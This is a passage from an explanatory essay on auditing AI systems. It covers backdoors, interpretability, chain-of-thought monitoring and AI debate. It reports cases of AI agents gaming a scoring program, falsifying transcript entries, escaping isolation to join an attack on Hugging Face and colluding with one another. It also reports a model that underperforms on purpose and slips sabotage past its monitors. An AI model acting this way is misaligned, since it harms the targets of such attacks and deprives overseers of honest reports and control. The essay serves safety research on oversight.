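| This computation is harmless | Nothing, until someone states exactly what counts as harm |

The claim about debt and income covers every possible applicant, but a trace records the network's computation for only one. If the network contains a backdoor that activates only for an income of 31,416, its traces for other applicants may show no sign of it, and an auditor could verify a million of them without discovering it.

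An auditor can check a formal proof that a program obeys a precise rule, such as never opening a network connection. A very capable AI could help by writing the proof, since a small proof checker can verify an argument that no person could have found. But the proof would not show that the program is harmless, because the AI may be able to do harm without breaking the rule, for instance by giving its user bad advice.

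### Sampling for meaning

If nobody can state the claim exactly, an auditor might still look through the trace for signs of trouble. This is much less reliable than sampling for false steps, because recalculating a sampled step exposes it if it is false, but to catch a correct step that serves a hidden aim, the auditor also has to recognise what the step is for.

Let *p* be the fraction of the trace that bears on the hidden aim, and *q* the probability that the auditor recognises such a part on seeing it. The formula for false steps then applies with *pq* in place of the share of steps that are false, so *k* random samples expose the aim with probability

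1 − (1 − *pq*)^*k*

If one part in a million bears on the aim, 99% detection takes the following number of samples:

| Chance of recognising a relevant part | Samples for 99% detection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 million |
| 10% | 46 million |
| 0.1% | 4.6 billion |
| 0% | No number is enough |

One person spending a minute on each of 46 million samples would need about 380 working years. If the auditor wrongly suspects one harmless sample in 1,000, the review would produce about 46,000 false alarms and four or five genuine finds.

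The formula is also too optimistic, because it treats each sample as an independent chance of recognition. An auditor who doesn't understand a plan the first time will probably not understand it the second time either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the auditor cannot understand the plan at all, and that otherwise the auditor has a 20% chance of recognising a relevant part. The average *q* is still 10%, but the chance of detection cannot exceed 50%, however many samples the auditor takes.

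Some aims don't appear in any single part of the trace. The loan network's approval rule, for example, emerges only from all eight weights together.

An auditor would therefore do better to look for the parts of a computation that matter most to a particular answer than to pick parts at random. Finding those parts requires a way to interpret the numbers.

### What researchers can read in a network's numbers

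The intermediate values in a neural network's trace are called activations. A single activation rarely means much, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many activations that correspond to a concept, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how features influenced one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This shows that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step.

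Researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed that it ended in 5. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The activations therefore showed how the model had computed the sum when its own explanation was wrong, which is what an auditor would want from them.

The method is laborious and limited, though. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that the method captured only part of the computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

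Access to a model's internals can also help people find a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the systems that graded it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes because the graders supposedly scored such recipes higher. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. So *q* isn't zero for an aim like this one. But the teams knew there was something to find, and they were more capable than the model, which wasn't trying to outwit them.

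There are also mathematical obstacles to interpreting a network. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10^90 possible subsets of neurons, so nobody can try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) showed that many versions of this problem probably have no efficient method that always works, even if an approximate answer would do. These results concern the worst case, and the paper also found less demanding versions that are manageable. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to interpret than the worst case, but those prepared by an adversary may not be. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant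 a backdoor that no efficient examination will detect.

A cryptographic audit can make interpretability more trustworthy by proving that a measurement is genuine. Suppose researchers find that a certain weighted sum of a layer's activations usually exceeds 1 when a model is writing something false. An operator could commit to the activations behind an answer and prove that the sum never rose above 0.2, without revealing the model. The auditor would then know that the sum belonged to that answer. But a low sum is only as informative as the research behind it, and a model whose training penalised high sums might learn to mislead people while keeping the sum low.

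### The readable part of the trace

Many current models also write out their reasoning in words before they answer. This chain of thought is much shorter than the activations, and people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes it as a chance to spot when a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

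OpenAI made this its main method for checking whether its training had produced the intended behaviour. According to Pachocki, the company rewards a model for the outcome of its reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, partly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

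Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, is more cautious. It reports that monitors can detect misbehaviour in current models, but warns that they might lose this ability with new training methods or even further growth in scale. It includes a set of tests to track whether they do.

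#### GPT-6 Astra

The reassurance weakened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The system card, which describes the model's testing, adds that merely telling Astra a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately (quoted in Gizmodo). Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain why Astra is harder to monitor, because the card also reports lower monitorability at most output lengths (quoted in The Stack).

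These results mostly come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

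That comparison is hard to interpret, however, because a model can receive fewer flags by behaving better or by revealing less. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release, OpenAI acknowledged that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring. The safety overview concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

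Pachocki gives several reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They can also do more without writing anything down. He hopes to recover some of the loss by combining the chain of thought with monitors trained on the network's internal values.

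Astra's design may also contribute. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model pass its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. Some of its reasoning therefore never appears in natural language. Pachocki and several colleagues objected that press coverage had caused undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had placed limits on the technique.

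If a model reasons through repeated passes through its layers, its execution would be no harder to check. A complete trace contains the activations from every pass, and a verifier can recalculate the twentieth as easily as the first. But as models do more of their reasoning this way, auditors would be able to read less of the trace, even though they could verify as much of it as before.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

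Even a readable record can be too long for people to read. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

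The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read all the transcripts. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits, and checked what they could by hand.

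#### What the record established

Some of Wijk and colleagues' findings are well supported. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test was much like a spot check, since each message either had a matching action or didn't.

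Motives required more interpretation. The analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and labelled the reasons each one had expressed. An agent could have several:

| Reason the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored its test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
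| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it was being tested on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose one main motive for each agent, they picked understanding the scoring program for about 60 and finding solutions or other records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. Greenblatt (2026) also puts interest in the scoring program first in a summary published under the same title, but omits the warning.

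The general conclusion is more certain than the numbers, because the agents' earlier behaviour also supports it. Many had impossible tasks, and they had already worked out how to generate the answers that would count as success. But they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify cheaters, a check OpenAI had never switched on, so they put great effort into making their cheating look legitimate. Their written reasoning made the purpose of this effort clear, while someone who saw only their actions would have struggled to explain it.

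The percentages depend heavily on the wording of the question. One automated search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering, found around 50%.

#### What the record might have concealed

It is harder to be confident about what the agents did not intend, because finding few signs of an intention is reassuring only if the searcher would have recognised more had they been there. The searches found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people rather than automated checks. They also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that did.

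The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it found further excuses for the behavior. The analysis agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to report on copies of itself. They noticed no lies, but say they might have missed some.

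The agents' messages to one another were often obscure because they used a dense shorthand, and the investigators admit that they don't know what some phrases mean. In the sampling formula, *q* was sometimes close to zero even though the investigators had the text.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained entries that agents had falsified to make it look as if they were running one command when they were running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. However, their search missed at least one agent that they knew had falsified entries, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

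An execution audit could help with this problem if it covered the machine that ran the command. Replaying that command would print "REAL" and reveal the mismatch. The mismatch would not show up in a replay of the neural network alone, because the network did receive "SPOOFTEST" as its input and responded accordingly.

### Setting two AIs against each other

If people have to rely on AI readers, they need a way to catch the readers' mistakes and lies. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. The debaters give opposing answers and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Training rewards them for winning. Irving and his coauthors hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy. An auditor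 would then not have to search a billion-step trace for something suspicious, because one debater would have an incentive to point it out.

If both debaters played perfectly, a judge of modest ability could in theory settle the same huge class of questions as in Shamir's theorem. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. The judge named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random from the digit, and 89% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing them.

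The debaters in this experiment could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them. A committed trace would put the same limit on debaters arguing about an AI's computation, who could choose which entries to open but couldn't change them.

#### Making honesty affordable

An honest debater may need an impossible amount of computation to play perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) for long computations that rely on human judgment, such as a literature review in which someone has to assess thousands of passages. The debaters simulate the process, including the human judgments, and find a step where they disagree. A person then has to judge only a few steps. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more.

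The result resembles refereed delegation, except that a person, rather than a simple program, settles the disputed step. It therefore depends on breaking the task into steps that people can judge reliably. A question such as "Is this plan safe?" may not break down into such steps.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose it supports a false conclusion with 1,000 claims, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which claim is wrong, and the judge can't check them all.

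Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In the example, the estimator could give every claim a 99.9% probability. If the claims are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all 1,000 are true, so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. To win, the prover has to pick out a claim whose estimate is wrong and defend that choice.

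The guarantee covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates change slightly. The argument in the example isn't stable, because if the estimate had been 99.99% instead, the conclusion would have had a probability of 90%. Such a small difference in estimates is very hard to argue about, so an honest prover with 1,000 true claims might be unable to establish its case. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter to an auditor have stable arguments.

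#### Debaters that would rather cooperate

All three versions of debate assume that each AI tries to win. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents OpenAI tested in July 2026 freely shared discoveries with no benefit to themselves, without being told to help one another. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. One OpenAI researcher suggested that this might be because some models were trained to work together. Training AIs to compete might well produce different behaviour. Still, copies of a model that share a hidden aim would be as unreliable in a debate as in refereed delegation.

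Using models from rival companies would help, but if one model were much more capable, the other might not be able to evaluate its plan well enough to flag problems.
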